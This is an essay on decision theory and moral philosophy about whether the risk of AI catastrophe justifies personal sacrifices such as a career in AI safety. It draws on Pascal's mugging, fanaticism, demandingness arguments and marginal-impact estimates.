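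The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 10%, and says he could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Justis agrees that a 10% risk would justify a lot of work on prevention, but it is far from "we're all probably doomed". He also thinks Ord's estimate is too high, because history is full of surprises that no forecaster allows for. By 2100 there could be a war between great powers, a terrible pandemic, or entertainment so absorbing that innovation slows down. He therefore divides the probabilities in elaborate long-range forecasts by about five, which reduces Ord's 10% to about 2%.

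Finally, he compares 2% with risks people already live with. He puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1%, from an opioid overdose at about 1.5%, and from cancer at about 14%. He knew two people who died of overdoses, and he doesn't think their parents should have worried about heroin when deciding whether to have a child. He advises wearing a seatbelt, staying sceptical and perhaps putting a little money into a pension.

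The division by five is the weakest step. Surprises can raise a risk as well as lower it. A war could wreck the chip industry or push governments into a race to build AI. Justis admits that the rule can't apply to every outcome at once. Dividing the 90% chance of *no* AI catastrophe by five would give 18%, and somebody could argue that "humanity keeps control of machines far cleverer than itself" is the elaborate prediction that needs discounting. The 2025 survey included forecasts that OpenAI would raise three of its danger ratings. The rule would have reduced their chances to 12%, 13% and 6%, but all three ratings rose. This doesn't refute the rule, because Justis meant it for longer-term forecasts, but he offers no record of its success.

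The best reply in the comments came from a reader who had expected from the title that Justis would argue people shouldn't change their plans much *even if* the risk is high. Instead, he argued that the risk is probably low and that low risks don't matter much to plans.

### If the risk is high but out of your control

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* around the start of 2026 for anxious young readers. He says that if there is some probability of doom that a person can't influence, the person should concentrate on the remaining probability. Americans and Russians did this during the Cold War, when they went about their lives despite a real chance of nuclear war.

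A hypothetical training course requires 30 units of money and effort from a student now and brings 100 units of benefit later, unless something destroys its value first.

| Chance that something destroys the course's value | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 68 |
| 25% | 75 | 45 |
| 70% | 30 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | −20 |

The student should take the course whether the chance of losing the payoff is 2% or 25%, so Justis's conclusion may hold even if his discount is wrong. It fails only when that chance is very high, or when the course would barely be worth taking without that risk.

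However, AI could make a qualification worthless without causing a catastrophe, by doing the job the student trained for. Several of Barak's readers worried about this. One said that when students ask for career advice, the honest answer is "I don't know", apart from a warning against entry-level software jobs. Another compared Barak, a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at an AI company, to someone on a hill telling people on the beach that they will be fine as a tsunami approaches. Barak accepted that he was financially comfortable, but answered that nobody is standing on a hill if the danger is extinction. He and the reader were talking about different risks, because savings and a secure position protect people from losing work to AI but not from extinction.

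A commenter also objected to Barak's Cold War example, arguing that nuclear war was never likely to kill everyone and that simple preparations would have saved many people. Society neglected those preparations, the commenter said, because it assumed that either nothing would happen or everybody would die. Barak replied that people may well have been wrong to let shelter programmes lapse, but were still wise not to live in fear. That is reasonable advice about worrying, but it doesn't settle whether AI risk is outside a given person's control, a question that anyone considering a career in AI safety has to answer first.

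### The argument as premises

Applied to a sacrifice made for other people's sake, such as leaving a secure job to work on AI safety, the argument can take this form:

1. The worlds in which AI arrives soon *and* your sacrifice changes what happens are unlikely.
2. You pay for the sacrifice in every world.
3. High stakes alone cannot make up for such a low probability.
4. Therefore, AI risk does not justify the sacrifice.

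Justis never set out the argument this way, though he came close two months later in *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots*. There he considers the reply that a vast future makes even slim odds worth pursuing, and says it starts to feel like Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff seems to demand a guaranteed sacrifice. The third premise depends on whether he is right to distrust such reasoning.

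The second premise is only partly true, because how much a person loses by making a sacrifice depends on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a degree would be worth 100 units to a student if AI arrives late, but only 20 if it arrives early and takes over the work she trained for. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of early arrival, she loses 60 units on average by leaving the degree. At 20%, she loses 84. A higher chance of early arrival therefore makes the sacrifice smaller, and it may also make her work on AI safety more urgent.

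### Three probabilities

The first premise conflates the chance that advanced AI arrives early, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the share of that risk that one person's work would remove. Multiplying them gives the *personal difference*, which is how much one person's work changes the probability of catastrophe. This counts only cases where AI arrives early, although the work might also help if AI arrives late.

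The figures in this table are invented. The last column treats the catastrophe as the death of all 8 billion people alive and ignores future generations.

| Early arrival | Catastrophe if AI arrives early | Share of the danger one person removes | Personal difference | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2.5 billion | 3.2 |
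| 50% | 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |

The AI safety leaders, whose median year for AGI was 2033, do not consider early arrival improbable. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were much more doubtful, but even they gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (on a different definition), which is far too high to dismiss. Moving from one group's view to the other's changes the personal difference by a factor of only two or three.

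The chance of catastrophe given early arrival is harder to find in surveys. Ord's 10% covers the whole century and already accounts for the possibility that AI never arrives, so multiplying it by the chance of arrival would count that possibility twice. If the chance of arrival this century were 80%, Ord's figure would imply a 12.5% chance of catastrophe once AI arrives.

How much one person can do depends little on either number. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* was written anonymously by someone who feared that everyone might die soon, but had only school-level maths and some basic web design, and could see no way to help. A person in that position can put early arrival and catastrophe at 90% each and still be able to make almost no difference. The writer was also finding it very hard to save money or look for a better job, so the fear was harmful and led to no useful work.

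People also make the opposite mistake and treat a large danger as proof that working on it is in their own interest. *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) quotes a claim that preventing an AI catastrophe now "requires only a sense of self-preservation". In the first row of the table, a career in AI safety would lower the worker's own chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a billion. Justis's 1% lifetime risk of a fatal car crash, spread over 80 years, is about one in 3 million per day. The career would therefore reduce the worker's risk of death by about one three-hundredth of the average daily risk from car crashes. Almost all the benefit goes to other people, so the main reason to do the work is goodwill towards them.

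Justis came to put much more weight on whether anybody can reduce the danger. In *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots*, he starts with a 6% chance that AI destroys the world. He supposes that some project could cut that risk by a tenth, and that people have a 10% chance of identifying it and a 10% chance of carrying it out. On these assumptions, the work would save 480,000 lives on average, making it worth up to $1.92 billion if a malaria charity can save a life for $4,000. But he thinks both of the 10% figures are far too optimistic. In the comments, he puts the chance of solving the problem between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

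A commenter named Erik found it strange that Justis thought there was a 94% chance that AI would not destroy the world anyway, yet was almost certain that nobody could remove the danger if it was real. Erik asked why Justis ruled out a danger that 1,000 researchers could deal with in ten years. He also distrusted the method, because people can get nearly any answer by splitting a claim into steps, guessing a reasonable-sounding probability for each and multiplying. His own estimate was closer to one in ten.

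Erik's objection is a good one, and it shows that most of the uncertainty is about whether humanity as a whole can prevent the catastrophe. The two men's estimates of that chance differed by a factor of at least 100, far more than estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and neither man had yet asked how much one extra person would add.

### Failed predictions of the end of the world

Another defense of the first premise is that people have wrongly expected the end of the world many times before. Ryan Briggs likened hopes and fears about AI to religious prophecy in *The AI Messiah*, a 2022 forum post. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, classes the "doomer scenario" among apocalyptic tendencies and cites a list of dates for which people have predicted an apocalypse.

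The best-documented case in America is William Miller, a farmer and preacher who concluded from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. Some left their crops in the fields or gave away their property, and had to live without them after the day passed. Their friends and neighbours had believed it too, which made the prediction feel more certain without adding any evidence.

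This history is a good reason to distrust the mood that Justis describes. Groups have felt sure many times that the world was about to end when no danger existed, so the feeling is poor evidence of danger, and so is agreement among friends who picked it up from one another. The history is also a reason people should be especially careful about steps they can't reverse.

But social pressure can also push people towards optimism. One of Barak's commenters worried that AI companies select for extremely hopeful staff, whether or not the facts justify hope. A reader who discounts safety researchers' fears because the researchers live among other worried people should discount a company's reassurance for the same reason.

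The history is much less informative about whether AI is dangerous. One commenter asked Briggs whether he was comparing AI only with religious claims of apocalypse or with other kinds of claim as well. The answer matters because Miller based his date on a reading of scripture, while forecasts of advanced AI are based on measured trends, and some of the same forecasters' short-range predictions have come true. The evidence for a catastrophe is weaker than the evidence for early arrival, since there are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from. The comparison with prophecy therefore weakens confident claims of doom more than it weakens predictions of early arrival.

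A resemblance to religion is also a poor test of truth. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, another 2022 forum post, by Ember, argued that climate scientists deserve more trust because predictions of AI doom resemble Christian ones and warnings about climate change do not. A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that climate circles also have strong apocalyptic tendencies. If so, people can talk in apocalyptic terms about a problem that is real and well measured.

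Counting failed predictions of human extinction can also mislead, because no one would survive a correct one to record it. Suppose 100 civilisations each hear ten such predictions, each with a 5% chance of being right. About 60 would survive all ten, and their historians would see ten failures out of ten, just as they would if the predictions had never had any chance of being right. The historians therefore couldn't conclude from a perfect record of failure that the next prediction is safe to ignore.

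This point applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. Most failed prophecies also had flaws that anyone can check, such as Miller's arithmetic with biblical dates. The point removes a reason to be confident that AI will be safe, but it isn't evidence that AI will be dangerous.

### Required, permitted or wise

"AI risk should not reshape your life" could mean that nobody has a duty to change their life because of it, that doing so would be wrong, or that it would be unwise. An act is *required* if it would be wrong not to do it, and merely *permitted* if a person may either do it or decline. Whether it is *wise* depends on the person's circumstances, abilities and alternatives. Giving up a career for a small chance of helping others is usually permitted, at least if the burden falls on the person who chooses it and not on children or a partner who never agreed to it. It is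 much harder to show that anyone is required to do so.

Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for demanding duties in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argues that a person who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. His general principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, however far away the victims are and however many other people could help. One person's career seems as minor compared with human extinction as muddy clothes are compared with a child's life.

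But the rescuer at the pond is almost certain to save the child, while someone who joins an AI safety group will probably never know whether it made any difference. If we extend Singer's principle to uncertain rescues, the duty depends on how much difference the person would make and on what else they could do. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, a career in AI safety saves eight lives on average. At $4,000 a life, a malaria charity could save as many for $32,000. Justis, who has pledged 10% of his income to charity, gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation for this kind of reason. So even a very demanding morality doesn't automatically require work on AI.

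Other philosophers reject a duty to do whatever brings the most good. Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagines George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he abhors. If he refuses, someone else will take it and do the work more zealously. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept, and a worried engineer might likewise have to join an AI company she considers reckless. Williams thought this answer was wrong. He argued that people's deepest commitments are part of who they are, and that requiring people to drop them whenever doing so would produce better consequences attacks their *integrity* by cutting them off from the convictions they act on.

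Williams did not think personal commitments always come first. In another example, a captain will shoot 20 captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams accepted that Jim should probably do it. A career in AI safety might protect far more people than Jim could save, but it is far less certain to save anyone.

Samuel Scheffler turned the permission to favour one's own projects into something like a rule in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). People may give their own interests up to M times the normal weight, so they may decline to do the most good unless the good lost is more than M times what they would sacrifice. Suppose that M is 100, and that changing career would be as bad for someone as losing a tenth of their life. They may then refuse unless the change would save more than about ten lives. In the first row of the table it saves eight, so they may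 choose whether to make the sacrifice.

On the last row, where the career saves 8,000 lives, the same rule makes the sacrifice a duty. Counting future generations would raise the numbers much further, eventually beyond any fixed multiple. Someone who wants to keep the permission to refuse when the stakes are very high has to set an absolute limit on what morality can demand, or deny that tiny probabilities should count in full.

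In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person has no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve a tennis backhand. Wolf thinks that none of these is essential to a good life, but that a life without anything like them is strangely barren, and she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. Her argument counts against treating total devotion as the standard everyone should aim for, a real temptation in a small community that believes the world is at stake. She doesn't deny that people have duties to strangers.

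Even when it is permissible to sacrifice a career to work on AI risk, doing so can be unwise. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thezvi warns that people who go into AI to help will, by default, end up working mainly on making it more capable, which makes the situation worse. One of Barak's commenters thought that even real safety work can backfire, because a company that feels safer will move faster and take as much risk as before. If either is right about a particular job, the person who gave up a career to take it has increased the danger. thezvi doesn't conclude that people should stay out of AI. He also thinks that living as though the risk didn't exist "leaves value on the table", although it does spare people despair, ruined finances and the loss of things that matter to them.

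## Whether small chances of huge stakes can justify a sacrifice

Justis suspected that people who chase slim odds for the sake of a vast future are falling for a trick. Expected value reasoning does make such a trick possible, because it sets no minimum probability. However unlikely success is, large enough stakes can make the attempt look better than a smaller but certain good. Philosophers have argued since the 17th century about whether to accept this.

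### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the *Pensées* (1670) that it is prudent to live as a Christian. A believer gains endless happiness if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if God does not. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is infinite, so living as a believer has a higher expected value than any life with finite rewards.

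One old objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods might reward other beliefs, or even disbelief. Another is that infinite rewards make it impossible to tell good plans from bad ones. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, an online survey of the problem, quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek on someone who will wager on God only if they win a one-in-a-billion lottery. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected reward as a lifetime of devotion.

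In *Pascal's mugging*, the stakes are finite but enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced the idea in a 2007 blog post about a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people otherwise. Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. In his version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a vast reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which Pascal values more than his wallet, so he hands it over.

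Almost everyone thinks Pascal should have refused to give the mugger his wallet. One reason is that bigger promises should be harder to believe. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who pointed out that very few people can ever decide the fate of a huge number of others. The chance of being one of those few shrinks as the number grows, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

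That is a reason to dismiss muggers, who offer no evidence for their promises. But a tiny probability can also be well founded. Astronomers might calculate, from good data on asteroids, that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction. Anyone who thinks that chance is too small to act on needs a reason other than lack of evidence.

### Fanaticism and its alternatives

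In this debate, *fanaticism* is the view that a big enough payoff can always make up for a low probability. On this view, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing a limitless number of happy lives. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but thinks every way of avoiding it is worse.

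In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why it is hard to avoid giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which looks like a good deal. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only a thousandth of its previous value. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and predictably dies that night.

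There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept that every swap is an improvement and that a series of improvements leaves a person better off. Someone who accepts both has to prefer the last ticket to the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call *recklessness*. The second is to refuse one of the swaps. This is *timid*, because it means turning down a larger payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The third is to deny that a series of improvements has to leave a person better off.

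Recklessness leads to strange behaviour. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with a probability of 1/2, 4 units with a probability of 1/4, 8 units with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore swap any prize they won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources searching for it instead of building a utopia.

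Timidity is just as awkward. A timid person might think a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. The most natural reason to think this is that value has an upper limit, so extra lives eventually add almost nothing. But then the importance of helping people on Earth would depend on what had happened elsewhere. If distant galaxies had already held enough happy life to bring the universe close to the limit, helping the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would hardly matter.

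Wilkinson also argues against timidity using the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society about which historians know little. Suppose someone would rather save one life for sure than take some tiny chance of any payoff, however large. This person judges options by the total value in all of history, so their uncertainty about life in the Indus Valley makes them uncertain of the total under both options. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Nearly everyone agrees that such an option is better, so the person should now gamble. Yet they know that if they removed the uncertainty through years of archaeology, they would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever they found.

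This argument is clever, but it applies only to someone who has a special kind of uncertainty and adds up all the value there has ever been. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines it together with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places, and finds neither persuasive as it stands. The general principles behind the two arguments conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions support it. So every existing theory of extreme gambles has serious drawbacks, and strange results in extreme cases can't settle which theory is right.

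### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton defends the timid view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because those who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had put forward this idea in a letter of 1714.

Monton's argument rests partly on the fact that people live only once. Someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly win about its expected value on average, but nobody lives long enough to do this when the odds are very long. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, Kaj Sotala has similarly suggested ignoring a probability if you would expect the event to happen less than once in your life. People choose a career only a few times, so this test would have them ignore a small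 chance of success in any career.

Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, even the long shots will succeed for somebody. Zhao argues similarly in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that each choice belongs to a series of decisions, and that all but the most risk-averse people, looking at the whole series, would prefer to maximise expected value every time.

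Both replies work best when the gambles are independent. If a million donors each fund a different unlikely medical project, some of the projects will succeed. But people trying to prevent human extinction are all betting on the same event, which can happen only once, so their luck won't average out in the same way. The long-run argument therefore gives less support to work on AI risk than to speculative medical research.

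Ignoring all chances below some cut-off also causes problems. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Pascal's mugging* points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Someone who ignores anything below one in a million would take this risk seriously when it is measured per century but dismiss it when it is measured per minute. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore improbable events become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a strict cut-off, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

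### A high risk and a small difference

When someone compares AI safety work to Pascal's mugging, a common reply is that the probability of catastrophe isn't small. The AI safety leaders' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment this century was 25%, and even 10% is an ordinary probability. The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues that Pascal's mugging doesn't show that Russian roulette is fine if the gun has more than ten chambers. It adds that people tend to call an argument a Pascal's wager when it would require them to change their lives, and that its author has never heard anyone use the label for the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine.

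This is a good reply for governments, which can do a lot about a 10% risk, but it doesn't settle what one person should do. In April 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used a story about a coin to explain why.

Suppose that at the end of time God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You say that this sounds like Pascal's mugging. He answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%. That 50% chance is no reason to hand over your wallet, because the chance that he controls the coin is still tiny.

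In the same way, the case for a sacrifice depends on how much difference the person can make, however likely an AI catastrophe is. The writer thinks one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is high enough to justify a sacrifice, because almost everyone is within about four introductions of presidents and the heads of AI companies. Those connections are a reason to reject absurdly small estimates of that chance, but they are little evidence of whether these leaders would listen.

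### Seatbelts and careers

Another writer on the forum argues that nobody should dismiss a one-in-a-million chance as Pascalian, because people routinely act on such chances and are thought sensible for doing so. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to end civilisation, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. People also vote in elections with tens of millions of voters, where a single vote is very unlikely to decide the result.

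The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a similar point with cycle helmets and seatbelts. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, replies that such precautions don't seem fanatical because they require almost no sacrifice, whereas a fanatic is willing to give up a great deal. For someone with 50 years left to live, a millionth of that time is about 26 minutes. Even if a seatbelt removes only half the risk, it saves the driver an average of 13 minutes of life and takes a few seconds to put on. A career is a much larger sacrifice than those few seconds.

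The reply is correct but incomplete, because expected value already takes the size of the sacrifice into account. A larger sacrifice needs a better chance or higher stakes to justify it, but that is no reason to treat the chance as zero. How much people give up for a career in AI safety also varies a lot. A programmer who moves to a well-paid job at a safety organisation may lose very little, as may an engineer who spends a career investigating near misses in aviation. The charge of fanaticism is much more serious for someone who gives up having children or spends savings they can't replace.

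Some people would accept or reject such a gamble depending on how much of their life it takes up. One commenter on the forum guessed that almost anyone who works on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 20,000 or less, and considered it Pascalian to devote a career to such odds. The commenter had no objection to voting, or to working on nuclear policy as one activity among many. Another replied that people wouldn't normally call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1-in-20,000 chance of winning if the tickets were worth more on average than they cost. Both comments are reasonable, because most people would buy a ticket in such a lottery but would not stake 40 years of work on it.

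### A thousand people who each change a little

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction, and 1,000 people could each reduce that chance by 1 in 20,000 by working on the problem. If their contributions simply add up, they reduce it by 5 percentage points, to 15%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 400 million lives on average, or 400,000 per worker.

Now suppose they all ignore any chance below 1 in 10,000. Each person's own contribution falls below that threshold, so nobody acts and the risk remains at 20%. Together they have passed up a benefit that none of them would call negligible. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* likewise argues that low individual odds can't be a reason for everyone to neglect a problem that people can do a lot about collectively.

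*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to keep the cut-off by judging similar actions together. A driver should consider the risk of a lifetime of driving, not of a single mile, and a donor should treat a $10 gift as part of everything humanity spends on the problem. On this approach, the thousand workers together have a 5% chance of success, so they should all go.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs in the group. If three of the thousand friends decide together, their combined chance is about 1 in 6,700, so they go, though each would have stayed at home if deciding alone. The danger and their abilities are the same in both cases. One reader asked whether the group should include the people who are creating the danger. If the group includes everyone's decisions about everything, hardly any chance is small enough to ignore, and the method gives the same answers as expected value.

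Another reader described a case in which each of the world's 8 billion people chooses between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible. If everyone ignores the risk, about 8,000 people will suffer the terrible outcome. The essay's author was willing to say that everyone had acted rationally and the 8,000 were just unlucky, but was much more inclined to add up the chances if each person could accept the inconvenience to protect somebody else. AI safety work is more like the second case, since nearly all of its benefit goes to other people.

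None of the thousand, however, can decide for the other 999. If contributions add up, each person's work is worth the same whether or not the others take part. Each person still has to decide whether saving 400,000 lives on average justifies a career with a 99.995% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. The example doesn't settle this, but it is a good reason to reject a cut-off as high as 1 in 10,000.

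A much lower cut-off avoids this result. Christian Tarsney argues that uncertainty about how much value the rest of the universe contains can make it permissible to ignore long shots. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* reports his suggestion that the practical limit may be around one in a billion. A chance of 1 in 20,000 is 50,000 times higher than that. Even below the limit, on Tarsney's argument, people may ignore a chance but don't have to.

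### Wanting to have made a difference

Someone can accept this arithmetic and still hate the thought of working for 40 years and changing nothing. Even the thousand workers together have a 95% chance of having no effect on whether humanity survives. Philosophers call this reluctance to risk making no difference *difference-making risk aversion*. A person who has it prefers a small contribution that is likely to succeed over a large one that probably won't, even if the large one has a higher expected value.

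Greaves, MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas criticise it in *On the desire to make a difference*. They argue that a benevolent person fundamentally wants the world to be better, and that wanting to be the one who improves it can lead to different choices. In an invented example, 12 patients have the same illness, which is equally likely to be either of two diseases. The table shows how many survive.

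| | If it is the first disease | If it is the second disease |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Treatment A | 11 | 1 |
| Treatment B | 1 | 12 |

Treatment A is sure to save one more patient than doing nothing would. Treatment B either saves 12 or costs nine their lives. A doctor who wants to be certain of having helped will choose A. But A gives equal chances of 11 survivors or one, while B gives equal chances of 12 or one, so B is better if all that matters is how many people live. (A doctor might still refuse B because it is worse to kill patients than to let them die.)

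The attitude can also lead whole groups to do worse. Suppose a million people can each either save one life for certain or take a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 10,000. They save a million lives if they all play safe, but if they all gamble, about 1,000 succeed and save roughly 10 million, with almost no risk of saving fewer than a million. This objection is weaker for AI risk, because everyone who works on it is gambling on the same event and the group can't be confident of success.

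It is reasonable to want one's own work to have mattered, and a person can count the likely disappointment as one of a career's drawbacks. But this desire is a poor guide to what would help other people most. Some people compromise by spending part of their effort on long shots and the rest on projects that will probably work.

### The chance of doing harm

In the coin story, the stranger either helps or does nothing, whereas AI safety work can also backfire. One reader pointed out that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects are increasing the danger, though they disagree about which ones.

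The case for a job therefore depends on its chance of preventing a catastrophe minus its chance of causing one. Suppose a job has a 1-in-20,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1-in-25,000 chance of causing it. The net benefit is only 1 in 100,000, so a thousand such workers would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, instead of the 5 points expected if the work had no chance of causing extinction. If the two chances were reversed, the work would do harm on average, and the enormous stakes would be an equally strong reason to avoid it.

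When people compare many options, the ones that look best tend to be those whose benefits they have overestimated, especially if the evidence is thin. In a 2011 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky argued that people should therefore adjust a surprising estimate towards what is normal, and do so more if it is rough.

The adjustment can be large. Suppose that careers devoted to doing good typically save about ten lives, give or take a factor of ten, and that a calculation for one particular career gives 400,000. If the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, combining the two gives a median of about 80 lives and an average of about 700. If the calculation is reliable to within a factor of three, the median is still over 50,000. Both results assume bell-shaped errors on a scale of powers of ten. Two people who accept expected value and start with the same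 calculation can therefore reach very different conclusions because they trust it to different degrees. Adjusting for reliability seems a better way to deal with doubtful long shots than a fixed cut-off, because a small chance that rests on good evidence keeps most of its weight.

### Counting only people now alive

The charge of fanaticism is strongest against arguments that rely on future generations. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that 10^24 beings could exist in the future. With so many lives at stake, even an extremely small reduction in the risk of extinction can matter as much as saving one person today.

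| Who counts | Number at stake | Reduction in risk worth one life saved for certain |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| Future beings | 10^24 | 1 in 10^24 |

For someone who counts future beings, spending $4,000 to reduce the risk by 1 in 10^20 would be 10,000 times better than saving a child from malaria with the same money. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* favors treating a chance that small as zero and giving to the malaria charity. Someone who counts only people now alive would also give to the malaria charity, without ignoring any probability, because a 1-in-10^20 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth less than a billionth of a life.

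The number of future people is also uncertain, unlike the number of people alive today. One critic of the usual defence of AI safety said that the tiny probability in question is the chance that the future will contain such vast numbers of people, not the chance of extinction. A high risk of extinction strengthens this objection, because a species that will probably die out soon is less likely to have septillions of descendants.

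Leaving future people out is a cautious assumption, and it doesn't require believing that future lives have no value. It limits the stakes to 8 billion lives, so nobody can justify accepting an ever smaller chance by imagining an ever larger population, but it doesn't solve the paradox of the devil's tickets. The chance can still be very small, as in the earlier example of a career that saves eight lives on average.

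A career in AI safety that lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 20,000 has a strong case even without counting future generations, if the estimate is sound and the risk of doing harm is much smaller. If the career lowers that chance by less than 1 in 8 billion, it would save less than one present-day life on average, and only the lives of future people could justify a large sacrifice.

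## Estimates of how much one person changes the outcome

The commenter who guessed that one person in AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most about 1 in 20,000 gave no calculation. Several people have tried to calculate this effect, most of them by estimating how much the whole field could reduce the risk and then working out one person's share. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the calculations are more useful for showing which guesses matter than for their answers.

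### Average and marginal impact

In an early estimate from 2022, Jordan Taylor tabulated the value of an AI safety career under different opinions about AI. In scenarios where safety work might matter, Taylor gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided it by the number of people expected to work in the field. Taylor concluded that only someone with a rather specific set of confident beliefs could think the work unimportant.

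A commenter objected that this division gives the *average* impact per person in the field, while someone deciding whether to join needs the *marginal* impact, which is what one more person adds. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% chance of averting disaster, and 500 would have had an 8% chance. The average impact is 1 in 10,000. But the second 500 added only 2 percentage points, or 1 in 25,000 each. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet.

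Marginal impact is lower than average impact if the first people in a field take on the most promising work. It can also be higher. Another reader of Taylor's table pointed out that one brilliant researcher might be unable to solve the problem alone, while a whole organisation could.

### A model with diminishing returns

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an online post, calculates marginal impact directly. (A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe.) It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. Going from one worker to 100,000 takes five tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase is worth 4 points. If the field already has N people, one more lowers the risk by:

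0.20 × ln((N + 1)/N) / ln(100,000)

The post's answer is 49 in a million, or about 1 in 20,000. That implies a workforce of about 350, which matches the post's figure for the size of the field at the time.

The result depends heavily on the size of the current workforce, N, because ln((N + 1)/N) is almost exactly 1/N. If the field is ten times larger, one more person adds a tenth as much. The size of the ideal workforce matters far less. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the result only from about 50 to 35 in a million.

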